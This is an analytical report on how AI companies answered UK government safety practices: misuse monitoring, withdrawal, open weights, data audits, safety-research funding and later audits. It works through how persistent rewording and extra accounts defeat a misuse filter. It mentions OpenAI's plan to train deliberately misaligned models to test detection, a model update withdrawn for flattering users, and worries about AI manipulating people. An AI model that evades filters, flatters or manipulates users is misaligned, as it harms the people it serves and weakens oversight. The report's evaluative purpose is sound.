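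A persistent user can get past filters that work most of the time. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests, and each reworded attempt has the same independent chance of success. Someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one request through. If the company bans users after their third blocked request, that chance falls to 14%. But a banned user who can open six more accounts gets 21 attempts in all, and the chance rises to 66%.

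The government suggested combining limits on suspicious accounts with "Know Your Customer" checks, which banks use to verify their clients' identities. The checks would be stricter for more dangerous models, for versions with fewer safeguards and for very heavy use. A company might offer some kinds of access only to verified businesses, charities and universities. It would also decide in advance when to share a user's information with the authorities.

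These controls can harm legitimate users. A safety researcher testing a model may look like an attacker, and a filter may block someone seeking help with self-harm. The government wanted users to be able to appeal against restrictions, and companies to sample blocked requests to estimate how many were harmless. It also warned that the filters could be misused. For instance, a classifier that scores how aggressive a text is could help someone train a more aggressive model.

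Some misuse becomes visible only over time, so companies also need records. The government noted that investigating a severe case might require logs from several months earlier, but that keeping everyone's conversations for that long could be a disproportionate invasion of privacy. It left each company to decide how long to keep them.

The last resort is to return to an earlier version of a model or withdraw it. To do this quickly, a company needs to know who can approve the decision, what kinds of misuse would justify it and how soon it must happen. The government suggested that companies rehearse the process and warn customers in advance, especially those in settings where a sudden loss of service could be dangerous.

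### What the companies wrote about monitoring

Donelan's department had asked for response times and for evidence that the monitoring worked. OpenAI replied that it was "continuing to scale our operations and reduce response time", but gave neither its current response time nor a target. Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft gave no figures either.

| Company | How it looked for misuse | What it said it could do |
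|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Automated filters and counts of repeated violations | Suspend customers or ask them to explain their use |
| Anthropic | Automated rules, with people reviewing difficult cases | Act automatically against violators |
| Google DeepMind | Automated and human review for its Bard chatbot; staff who watched public posts for new threats | Block harmful content |
| Inflection | Round-the-clock monitoring with automatic alerts | Block users and limit the harm from a new weakness |
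| Meta | Reports from users, reviewed by staff | Use the reports in further training |
| Microsoft | Automated detection of repeated abuse in its cloud service for OpenAI's models | Contain problems and add safeguards |
| OpenAI | Its own investigations and reports from outside | Change its rules, safety systems and models |

Inflection explained most clearly who would respond to misuse. Its "tripwire" systems alerted on-call safety staff to unusual behaviour, such as a systematic effort to defeat the model's safeguards, and the staff had the authority to block the people responsible. The company was also experimenting with using language models to find misuse.

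Amazon described its filters in the most detail. A classifier assigned a type of harm and a level of confidence to each request and answer on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. No person read the text, and Bedrock did not store it. This protected customers' privacy but prevented Amazon from reviewing old conversations to work out how someone had misused a model. Amazon would have to rely on its classifier statistics and on what the customer chose to disclose.

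Anthropic made the opposite choice, which it explained in its answer on training data, *Data input controls and audit*. It said it kept business customers' conversations for 90 days if they might break its rules, could keep flagged conversations from consumer products for up to two years, and kept scores from its safety classifiers for seven years. These were the most specific figures any company gave on a misuse practice, but they did not appear in Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*.

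Anthropic's answer is a single paragraph about an enforcement team, automatic thresholds and regular audits of the classifiers. Anthropic also said it would share information with governments or other AI companies about "sufficiently concerning violations occurring on other platforms". It did not say what it would report about violations on its own platforms.

Google DeepMind staff searched social media, news and trade publications for signs of new threats to its systems. Such searches can reveal only attack methods that people discuss openly. The company also reported, in the passage on benefits that Gray criticised, that more than a million people had used the AlphaFold database, potentially saving research "trillions of dollars".

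Microsoft mostly referred readers to its other answers, which described several of the controls the government wanted. It filtered requests and outputs across its service for OpenAI's models, and it limited the length of Bing Chat conversations to stop them from drifting. The Cambridge reviewers did not separately explain Microsoft's marks on misuse, so it is unclear how much credit they gave for the other answers.

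### Reports on banned accounts

The government also wanted companies to publish information about broad patterns of misuse, such as the number of users they had banned. OpenAI did not promise this in its response, but it later began publishing regular reports about the operations it found. By October 2026 it had been doing so for about two and a half years.

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI described two influence campaigns in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* and said it had banned the accounts behind them. The operators of one, a Russian campaign, ran a fake research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora there. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of its work seemed designed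 to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents.

The second campaign was Iranian and used seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). It posted more after the US-Iran war began that year.

Filters would probably have missed much of this activity. A request for a news article about Ukraine looks the same whether it comes from a journalist or from someone posing as one. In the Russian campaign, the center's local employees apparently did not know who they were working for, and they wrote much of its published material themselves. Investigators had to link accounts to each other and to evidence from outside ChatGPT.

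OpenAI had worked this way in an earlier case. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, published on 25 August 2026, describes how OpenAI began by investigating AI-generated social media posts, which led it to a supposed expert institute based in Israel. The institute's website carried copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that portrayed Russia favourably. OpenAI judged that the campaign had reached relatively small audiences.

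Such reports are more useful to other companies and to journalists than a count of bans, because they describe methods that readers can look for elsewhere. They are weaker evidence that the monitoring works, because OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it has found, so the reports do not show how many it missed. A ban also does not stop the operators from moving to another company's model or to one they can run themselves.

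Anthropic has since explained its own monitoring more fully in *Building safeguards for Claude*, which describes classifiers built from versions of Claude, each of which looks for a particular kind of violation while people are using the model. Inflection was trying out this approach in 2023. *Building safeguards for Claude* also reports that, before releasing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic's testing found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. In response, Anthropic developed new ways to detect this misuse and gave itself the option of switching the tool off for suspicious accounts. By November 2026, however, Anthropic considered its misuse filters too weak for its next frontier models and was holding back their general release.

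### Withdrawing a model

No company in the Cambridge review met the practice on preparing to withdraw a model, but several described parts of it. Amazon could suspend a customer and Inflection could block a user, but these measures help only when a few people cause the problem. If thousands of users have learned the same jailbreak, the company may have to change or remove the model. Microsoft came closer by saying it regularly tested its incident response plans, though it did not mention withdrawal.

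The rollbacks that Google DeepMind was considering would have relied on tracking each deployment "of the model and its derivatives". Derivatives are versions adapted from the original, often for a particular product. If a company withdraws a model but not its derivatives, the same dangerous ability may remain available in them.

OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the updated model flattered its users. The episode showed that a developer can reverse a release after millions of people have started using it, provided the model runs on computers the developer controls. The government had planned for withdrawal mainly as a response to misuse, but the same preparations are useful when a model behaves badly without being misused, as GPT-4o did.

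A decision made outside the company can also lead to a withdrawal, as when Anthropic cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US export controls of 2026. The UK government's advice to warn customers about possible withdrawals therefore applies even to developers that never expect to withdraw a model by choice.

### The dispute over open weights

Almost none of these controls work on copies of an open-weight model that people run themselves. The UK government concluded that many of its practices for preventing misuse were "unavailable" to companies that released higher-risk models with open weights. Such companies could still try to enforce their licences. Meta's Llama 2 licence prohibited certain uses, but Meta would have to learn of a violation before it could act.

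Meta argued that openness also makes models safer. It had released more than a thousand models and software frameworks over a decade. It said that thousands of outside contributors could find and fix problems faster than one company, but accepted that an open licence was not appropriate for every model. The government agreed in part, writing that open access to low-risk models could improve understanding of AI safety by letting more people examine and test them.

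These benefits are strongest for research. An outsider with the weights can study how a model works internally and test it without asking permission, which the government wanted companies to allow in some form. Flaws are harder to fix in an open model. Meta can publish a corrected version, but people who want to exploit a dangerous weakness can keep the old one. Finding flaws quickly therefore does less to prevent misuse of an open model than of one the developer can update for everyone.

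Other companies can add some of the missing controls. Microsoft, for example, turned on its content filters by default for the Llama 2 models it hosted for customers. Those filters only cover misuse through its service, so an attacker can avoid them by downloading the model and running it elsewhere.

Meta had some reason to complain about its low marks on misuse. The government stated that "this section focuses on models deployed via API services", but Meta is best known for releasing open models, so the reviewers judged it against practices written for a different kind of release. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues did not discuss this limit, although they quoted the government's remarks on open models from the same passage.

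But Meta also ran AI assistants on its own platforms, where it could filter requests, restrict users and withdraw a model. The UK's question applied fully to these services, and Meta answered it by referring readers to its previous section, which covered reports from users. In its answer on data, Meta mentioned that automated systems and people reviewed conversations with its AI features, partly to keep personal information out of the models' answers. It may also have been monitoring for misuse, but it did not say so. Its low marks were therefore partly the result of a poor answer, and would have been hard to avoid even if the reviewers had ignored Llama.

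Meta (2025) later wrote in its frontier framework that "we intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem", but only if a model's risk was moderate or lower. Meta would keep a high-risk model within a core research team until it had reduced the risk. It also promised to consider how other people might enhance a model after release, which matters more when the developer cannot withdraw the model. Meta released Llama 4 as an open-weight model two months after publishing the framework.

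The framework describes some attacks quite precisely. In one, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find, and does so much faster or more cheaply. But Meta said testing methods were not yet advanced enough to set a definitive number for "significant" help, so senior staff would make the final judgement. For models below the framework's highest risk level, they would also weigh the benefits of release.

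Another part of Meta's framework could weaken its limits over time. The framework covers a catastrophic outcome only if nobody can already cause it, at the same scale and cost, "with existing tools and resources". If those resources include other developers' open models, Meta can make the kind of comparison with rivals that Anthropic had ruled out in 2023. Meta has a fair reason for the rule, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already available.

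### What an audit of training data involves

Removing dangerous material before training is one of the few controls that can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights. A user can train an open model to stop refusing requests, but has to find and supply any specialist knowledge the model never learned.

Under the government's practices, a company would check before collecting data that it has a legal basis for using it, and would consider any copyright restrictions. It would also collect no more than it needs. The government pointed to research on "data pruning", in which developers discard less useful material and can get a better model from less data.

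The company would then audit the data for information that could make a model more dangerous, such as instructions for making weapons. It would also look for private details, bias, misinformation and harmful content such as child sexual abuse material. Training sets are too large for people to read, so classifiers would do most of the searching and people would check the results. Biosecurity experts might have to help decide what to look for, because a passage useful for making a biological weapon may look harmless to anyone else.

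If a test after training shows that a model has a dangerous ability, the developer can also audit the training data for material that may have led to it. The government regarded the amount and variety of data as "simple, reliable predictors of risk", so they would give companies a rough warning even when a targeted search found nothing.

After an audit, a company could remove the harmful material or use it, for example to train a model to recognise and refuse related requests. It could also add data about groups of people whom the original set represented poorly. The government warned that a model may be able to work out missing information from what remains, so it recommended combining removal with filters and training to refuse.

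The same checks would apply to the smaller datasets that developers and their customers use for fine-tuning, which have a large effect on a model's behaviour for their size. Checking customers' data conflicts with what cloud companies promise them. Amazon said it would not access customers' content without their agreement, and Microsoft reserved fine-tuning data for the use of the customer who supplied it. The government suggested methods that protect privacy. Amazon's automated filters for Bedrock, which classified prompts without anyone reading them, might be one such method, but Amazon did not say it applied them to fine-tuning data.

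### What the companies disclosed about their data

Most of the companies kept to the concerns named in the letter, such as privacy, copyright and bias, and left out dangerous capabilities.

| Company | Check it described | What it looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A review of each dataset for its Titan models | Bias, toxic content, legal problems and poor quality |
| Anthropic | None for training data | – |
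| Google DeepMind | A review of each request to use data | Problems with origin, content or licence |
| Inflection | A review of all data by its lawyers and chief executive | Whether to use the data, and on what terms |
| Meta | A privacy review of each dataset for Llama 2 | Personal information |
| Microsoft | Assessments that product teams might have to carry out | Suitability, quantity and inclusiveness |
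| OpenAI | Filters | Hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that collect personal information |

In their answers on data, none of the seven companies said they searched for material about weapons or cyberattacks. Amazon came closest, saying in its answer on misuse that it screened out data that could compromise the "reliability or safety" of its models. The companies may have had a chance to notice the gap, because the government shared its paper with them at some point before publishing it.

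Google DeepMind described the most concrete procedure. Anyone who wanted to use data for research, including training a frontier model, had to submit a request to a dedicated team. Specialists in research, ethics, security, law and commercial matters then helped review where the data came from, what it contained and what its licence allowed, and staff documented the review. The team might filter the data before approving it. It then catalogued and stored the data and controlled who could use it. The Cambridge reviewers singled out this policy as notable and novel.

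A procedure like this is a natural place for a company to search for dangerous material, since every dataset should pass through it before reaching a model. However, the only example of filtering Google DeepMind gave was removing data to comply with the law. Much information that could help someone make a weapon is legal to publish, so a check for legality would not remove it.

Inflection's review involved more senior people but was probably less detailed, since a chief executive can decide whether to use a dataset but cannot examine billions of words for dangerous passages. Inflection also said that it mostly used the same public datasets as other companies and academic researchers, so problems in those datasets could have affected many models at once.

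OpenAI described its data sources more clearly than most developers did. The vast majority of its data was publicly available information from the internet. It also used licensed material and contributions from users and human trainers, and it did not seek out pages behind paywalls. Website owners could block its crawler, the program that collects pages, and artists could ask OpenAI to exclude their images from training for future versions of DALL-E. These options address copyright and consent but do little about dangerous knowledge, because a page with instructions for a weapon stays in the data unless its owner opts out or OpenAI removes it.

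Meta gave the most figures, reporting that it trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens of publicly available data and refined it with more than a million examples annotated by people. It excluded data from its own users and from certain sites with a lot of personal information, such as directories. It did use public Facebook and Instagram posts, but not private ones, for the AI features it announced in autumn 2023.

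In its answer, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot assistants in court if they were sued for copyright infringement over the assistants' output, and to pay any damages. The promise applied only if customers had used the built-in filters. It protects customers from the consequences of the training data but does not reveal what the data contains.

Anthropic wrote only about its users' data, including how long it kept conversations and when it could train on them. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought it had misunderstood the question, and it lost more marks here than in any other area. The mistake is surprising if Anthropic received the wording that Amazon reproduced, which asked about data "throughout the AI lifecycle, including pre-training". Anthropic may have had checks on its training data that it failed to describe, so its low marks are better evidence that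 it answered the question badly than that it lacked such checks.

Anthropic has since published a *Model training notice*, which lists its data sources as public web pages, datasets that it buys or obtains from others, and some material from users, including conversations flagged for breaking its rules. The datasets from others may include printed texts and private collections from businesses. Anthropic's crawler does not enter password-protected pages and obeys websites' requests not to collect their content.

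### Letting outsiders examine the data

The government wanted companies to invite independent auditors to examine their training data and to publish the main findings, with more sensitive details going to regulators. No company in the Cambridge review met this practice. The government recognised that companies regard their data as valuable intellectual property, and that a dataset may contain private information that an auditor should not see. A tool that finds personal details to remove them could also help a criminal collect them.

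One suggestion was to give auditors a synthetic dataset, an artificial substitute without the sensitive parts. This would protect privacy, but auditors would have to trust the company that the substitute resembled the original. Another was to let auditors search the real data through a system that limits what they can see. This is the better method for finding dangerous information because auditors could check for themselves whether a particular kind of material was present.

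The European Union has since required a more modest form of openness, in which developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training data. A newspaper could use such a summary to judge whether a developer has probably trained on its articles. But a biosecurity expert would still need to search the data itself to find out whether it included a method for making a pathogen more dangerous.

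## Research on AI risks and the promises of resources for it

Many of the safeguards the UK government wanted depended on methods that did not yet work well, so it also asked companies to do research on the risks of AI. All seven companies described some research, but few said how much they would spend on it. OpenAI made the most specific promise, which was to give a new team a share of its computing power, but it closed that team within a year.

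### Why the companies all did well

The UK government listed four practices for companies: researching how to make AI safer, building tools to defend people against harm from their systems, studying the systems' effects on society with outside researchers, and publishing the results unless doing so might cause harm. It argued that companies were in a special position to do this work because they had the computing power, data and skilled staff, and controlled information that other researchers needed.

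The general research practice covers ten subjects, including how models work internally, privacy, bias and crime. One is reducing how often a language model makes things up, which any company selling a chatbot would want to do anyway. The government did not suggest how much money, staff or computing power to commit, so a company could meet the practice with a small team working on a few of the subjects.

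Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues found that all six companies they scored had met the government's request on AI risk research, and thought the government should tighten the wording of that request. They called OpenAI's safety research "excellent". Meta also scored well for research, although it finished last overall.

The other practices were more demanding. The government wanted defensive tools ready by the time a company released a system, and suggested that the company might have to delay the release until they were. No company promised such a delay in its answer on research. The government also wanted a fair process for giving researchers access to models, in which companies would not turn away researchers they expected to be critical. Anthropic had given selected researchers access to Claude since 2022, before it sold the model, and Google DeepMind was opening one of its models to outside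 researchers. Neither company explained how it chose the researchers.

Soares had a more basic objection to the UK government's one-line summary of this research as a way to "identify and address the emerging risks". To him, this suggested that companies would watch their language models for risky behaviour and fix each problem before moving on. He thought it likely that current methods of building AI could never be made safe for systems far more capable than people, and that developers would need very different ones. He would have preferred the government to ask for "technical AI alignment research", because that left more room for researchers to conclude that developers should abandon a whole approach.

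The government's longer paper partly answers this objection by including alignment among the ten subjects. But its examples of poor alignment are mostly faults that companies were already trying to correct one at a time, such as offensive answers and failures to refuse harmful requests. Gray thought OpenAI had answered the harder question anyway, by admitting that its existing methods relied on human supervision and would not work for AI much smarter than its supervisors.

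### What each company offered

Only three companies gave figures for money or computing power.

| Company | Money or computing power | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A $20 million programme shared with the US National Science Foundation; about $1 million for a set of research awards | University research on fairness in AI |
| Anthropic | No figure | Work by six internal teams; model access for selected researchers |
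| Google DeepMind | A $20 million fund from Google | Grants to think tanks and universities |
| Inflection | No figure | An internal team on psychology and sociology |
| Meta | "Substantial investments", with no figure | Policy experiments and a network of academics |
| Microsoft | No figure | Grants for 125 projects at 75 institutions |
| OpenAI | 20% of the compute it had secured by June 2023; a $1 million grant programme | Alignment of superintelligence; cybersecurity |

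Google's $20 million fund, announced that summer, was for future work on questions such as how AI affects global security and jobs, and how to govern it. Amazon's $20 million went to a three-year programme that began in 2019 and had supported 70 academics and 283 publications. This is good evidence of past spending, but it did not commit Amazon to anything new. Amazon also summarised five recent papers, all on bias, fairness or privacy, and listed $15 million in scholarships for 3,000 students learning machine learning. The scholarships may bring more people into the field, but they do not pay for research on risks.

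Microsoft chose its 125 projects through a call for proposals that also covered useful applications of AI and discoveries in the natural sciences, so not all of them concerned risks. Meta gave the most space to Open Loop, a programme in which companies and policymakers try out draft rules for new technology. Open Loop may lead to better regulation, but it is not research into how models behave.

Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* is a single paragraph that names the six teams and mentions a new team, led by a former UK government official, to test for severe threats. It gives no budget, staff numbers or deadline, so Anthropic, which had the highest overall score, made no checkable promise about research.

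Inflection did set a rough date, promising to release its research "as we enter 2024" on how an AI companion could help people grow "over a period of years or even decades". Gray, who read the response after publishing his ranking, worried that an AI skilled in human psychology could also be good at manipulating people, and saw no sign that Inflection was researching that danger. Most of Inflection's staff left for Microsoft in March 2024.

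In July 2025, Amazon and Anthropic backed the Alignment Project, a £15 million scheme led by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to MLex's *Amazon, Anthropic back UK-led AI Alignment Project* (2025). The project offers academic and non-profit teams grants of up to £1 million, and the two companies provide extra computing power, according to City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic*. The £15 million is the size of the whole project, not the two companies' contribution.

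### OpenAI's plan for superintelligence

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, almost four months before it published its response to the UK. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team worked on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which OpenAI thought could arrive within the decade.

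OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out a plan to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a very large amount of computing power. To make the system trustworthy, OpenAI would first develop ways to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, partly by using other AI systems to help check the answers. OpenAI would then automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the system's internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods could detect them.

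Leike acknowledged in a 2023 interview that nobody knew how to align a system vastly smarter than people. He argued that researchers had to align only the next generation of models, which could then help align the one after. But if Soares was right about current methods, each generation would inherit the flaws of the last, and the people in charge would become less and less able to notice them.

OpenAI aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years, by July 2027. A solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety experts. OpenAI acknowledged that it might fail.

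Leike wrote of the commitment at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

### How the team ended

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising superintelligence. Sutskever, one of the team's leaders and a member of OpenAI's board, had voted in November to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work.

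OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into broader research. OpenAI moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other teams.

Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to 20%, citing six people familiar with its work. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budgets. Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. One said the shortage kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. Five of the six said the problem grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman, when the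 team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the problem had existed from the start.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike had complained publicly. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

A *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. Another summary, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, adds that the team often had to use the oldest hardware. If so, the percentage may overstate the resources the team received, because older chips are usually slower for this kind of work.

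Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that the company's safety work had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model". They put more weight on rigorous testing of models in development than on theories about future ones. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation so that they would not be isolated. Safety researchers may have more influence when they work alongside the people who build the models, but without a separate team, outsiders had no obvious way to follow what happened to the computing power.

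On 21 May, OpenAI (2024) published ten safety practices for the Seoul summit. It promised that its investment in safety "will only increase over time", but did not mention the 20%.

### Why the 20% was hard to check

OpenAI based its promise on the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, not on what it would have later. It did not say when the team would receive its share. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year.

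If the computing power OpenAI had secured could do 100 units of work a year, the team would get very different amounts under the three readings.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

A fixed amount also becomes a smaller share as a company grows. If OpenAI's computing capacity had started at 100 units and doubled each year, it would have had a total of 1,500 units over the four years. The team's share would have been 5.3% under the most generous of these interpretations and 1.3% under the other two. Some readers in 2023 took the promise to mean 20% of nearly all the computing capacity OpenAI would have over the period, because "secured" could include chips it had ordered but not yet received.

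The *New Yorker*'s figure of 1% to 2% is far too low for either of the first two readings, but it could fit the third. OpenAI could therefore have argued in May 2024 that it still had more than three years to keep its promise, though closing the team made that argument much weaker.

OpenAI's wording also changed between July and October. In July it said it was "dedicating" the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work towards the 20%. In its October response to the UK, OpenAI said only that it "plan[ned] to dedicate" the compute, and left out the four-year period for using it. But OpenAI also tied the promise more closely to the new team, which made it harder to claim that work elsewhere in the company counted.

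OpenAI would have avoided most of these disputes if it had promised a specific number of chip-hours each quarter. It might have been reluctant to reveal how much computing power it had, but it could have asked an outside auditor to confirm the share that went to safety research.

### Where the work went

Some of the research continued in other teams at OpenAI, and some moved to competitors. Leike joined Anthropic later in May 2024 to work on similar problems. According to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) had left by August.

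The four-year goal has seven months left. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability suggests that the company still considers controlling such systems an unsolved problem. The team that set the goal will not meet it, but it could still be met by another company or with much more help from AI.

### Measuring the effort

There is little public information on what share of their resources the companies gave to safety research in 2025 and 2026. The *New Yorker* published its figure in 2026, but the figure is for a team that closed in 2024. The Alignment Project's £15 million has a clear date and purpose, but it is not a measure of research inside the companies.

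Staff numbers are one possible measure, but they depend on job titles. When OpenAI reassigned the Superalignment researchers, a count of people on safety teams would have fallen even if the researchers had all kept doing the same work. Fortune's figure includes people who left but not those OpenAI hired or moved into similar jobs.

Counting publications favours research that is easy and safe to publish. Amazon could cite 283 papers on fairness from one programme. A company studying how models might help with biological weapons may have good reason to publish almost nothing, and the government had advised companies to withhold dangerous results.

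Figures for computing power are harder to inflate, but some useful safety research needs little of it. All these measures also depend on what counts as safety research, which is unclear. Microsoft described part of its research as a search for "more capable and aligned forms of AI". OpenAI attributed the improved safety of its models partly to "building smarter models", which make fewer factual errors and are harder to trick into harmful answers. If such work counts as safety research, a company could report a large investment in safety while spending the money on work it would have done anyway.

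## What later audits found, and whether the 2023 scores predicted it

Three groups have since reviewed the same companies in more depth than the Cambridge team could in a few days. University researchers checked what companies had done about their White House commitments, and the non-profit SaferAI scored frontier safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, has graded companies four times. Anthropic came first or second every time, as its 2023 score suggested. OpenAI did better than its fourth place in 2023, and Meta's position depended on what the reviewers measured.

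### The White House commitments at the end of 2024

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their original wording. They scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, including all seven that answered the UK government's request. The commitments overlap with six of the UK government's nine areas and leave out capability scaling, misuse monitoring and training data.

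A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The team ignored leaks and press reports. Two members separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first signatories, came last with 13%. The seven companies that responded to the UK's request averaged 69% and scored higher than the full group on every commitment.

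| Commitment | All 16 companies | The seven that answered the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and provenance | 92% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 76% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 71% |
| Information sharing | 50% | 75% |
| Red teaming | 35% | 57% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 43% |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 34% | 71% |
| Security of model weights | 17% | 38% |

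The watermarking result overstates how well companies did, because the commitment covered only sound and images, and companies that generated neither got the points automatically. Anthropic, for example, received full marks although its assistant produced only text. The seven companies in the study that had image or sound models averaged 84%, which was still the highest result for any commitment.

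Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Inflection, scored zero on weight security. Meta had told the UK it would run an insider threat programme for unreleased models, but Anthropic was the only company credited with having one. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep some defences secret. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so Wang and colleagues thought the others could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

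Some points were easy to earn because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something that worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They said they scored this way because the commitments were vague and never defined what would count as keeping them.

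### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

The White House study could not test capability scaling, the area in which the companies had differed most in 2023. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined it directly in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments.

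Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, while the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. Anthropic's 34% does not mean that its policy had become worse since it scored 82% in the Cambridge review. A company could have scored 54% by copying the best existing provision on each criterion, and that figure is a better guide to what was feasible.

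Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Meta did best, with 22%, because it listed the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. A company could use the same definition whether it tolerated a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster each year. The IAPS researchers had raised a similar problem with Anthropic's first policy.

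All 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside testers' findings. None of the seven companies had made that promise in 2023 either.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) graded six companies on 42 indicators. For later editions, the institute gathered evidence from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. A panel of outside experts then graded each company in six domains, including current harms and governance, using their own judgment to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades on a US scale where an A+ is worth 4.3 points.

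The latest edition of the index, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators. The Future of Life Institute still listed it as current in early December. The index has never graded Amazon, Microsoft or Inflection.

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | C (2.13) | D+ (1.32) | D+ (1.55) | F (0.65) |
| July 2025 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C- (1.76) | D (1.06) |
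| December 2025 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) | D (1.10) |
| July 2026 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |

All four companies scored higher in the second edition than in the first, but the institute also cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33, so some of the rise may come from that change. Letter grades can also exaggerate small differences in score. OpenAI's grade dropped from a C+ to a C in 2026 because its score fell by 0.03.

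The 2026 edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute quoted one reviewer as writing that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet the panel's grade for Anthropic's safety framework rose from C+ to B-. Meta's rose from D+ to C-, while Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C.

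Reviewers had reasons to reward Anthropic, whose framework they considered the most detailed. They also liked its risk tiers and its outside checks on whether the company follows its own procedures. Two members had also left the panel and one had joined, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any reviewer thought the policy had improved overall. But a company's grade for its framework can rise after it removes the promise that its critics valued most.

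### How far the 2023 order held

The table gives each company's score and, in brackets, its rank among the companies shown.

| Company | Cambridge review, 2023 | White House study, end of 2024 | Framework assessment, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% (1) | 80% (2) | 34% (1) | 2.66 (1) |
| Google DeepMind | 75% (2=) | 77% (3) | 20% (4) | 2.01 (3) |
| Microsoft | 75% (2=) | 73% (4) | 18% (5=) | Not graded |
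| OpenAI | 74% (4) | 83% (1) | 33% (2) | 2.28 (2) |
| Amazon | 58% (5) | 67% (5=) | 18% (5=) | Not graded |
| Meta | 48% (6) | 67% (5=) | 21% (3) | 1.32 (4) |

The text of the White House study gives Anthropic and Microsoft 83% and Google 80%, but its scores for the individual commitments add up to the lower figures in the table. The table's figures also match the paper's group averages.

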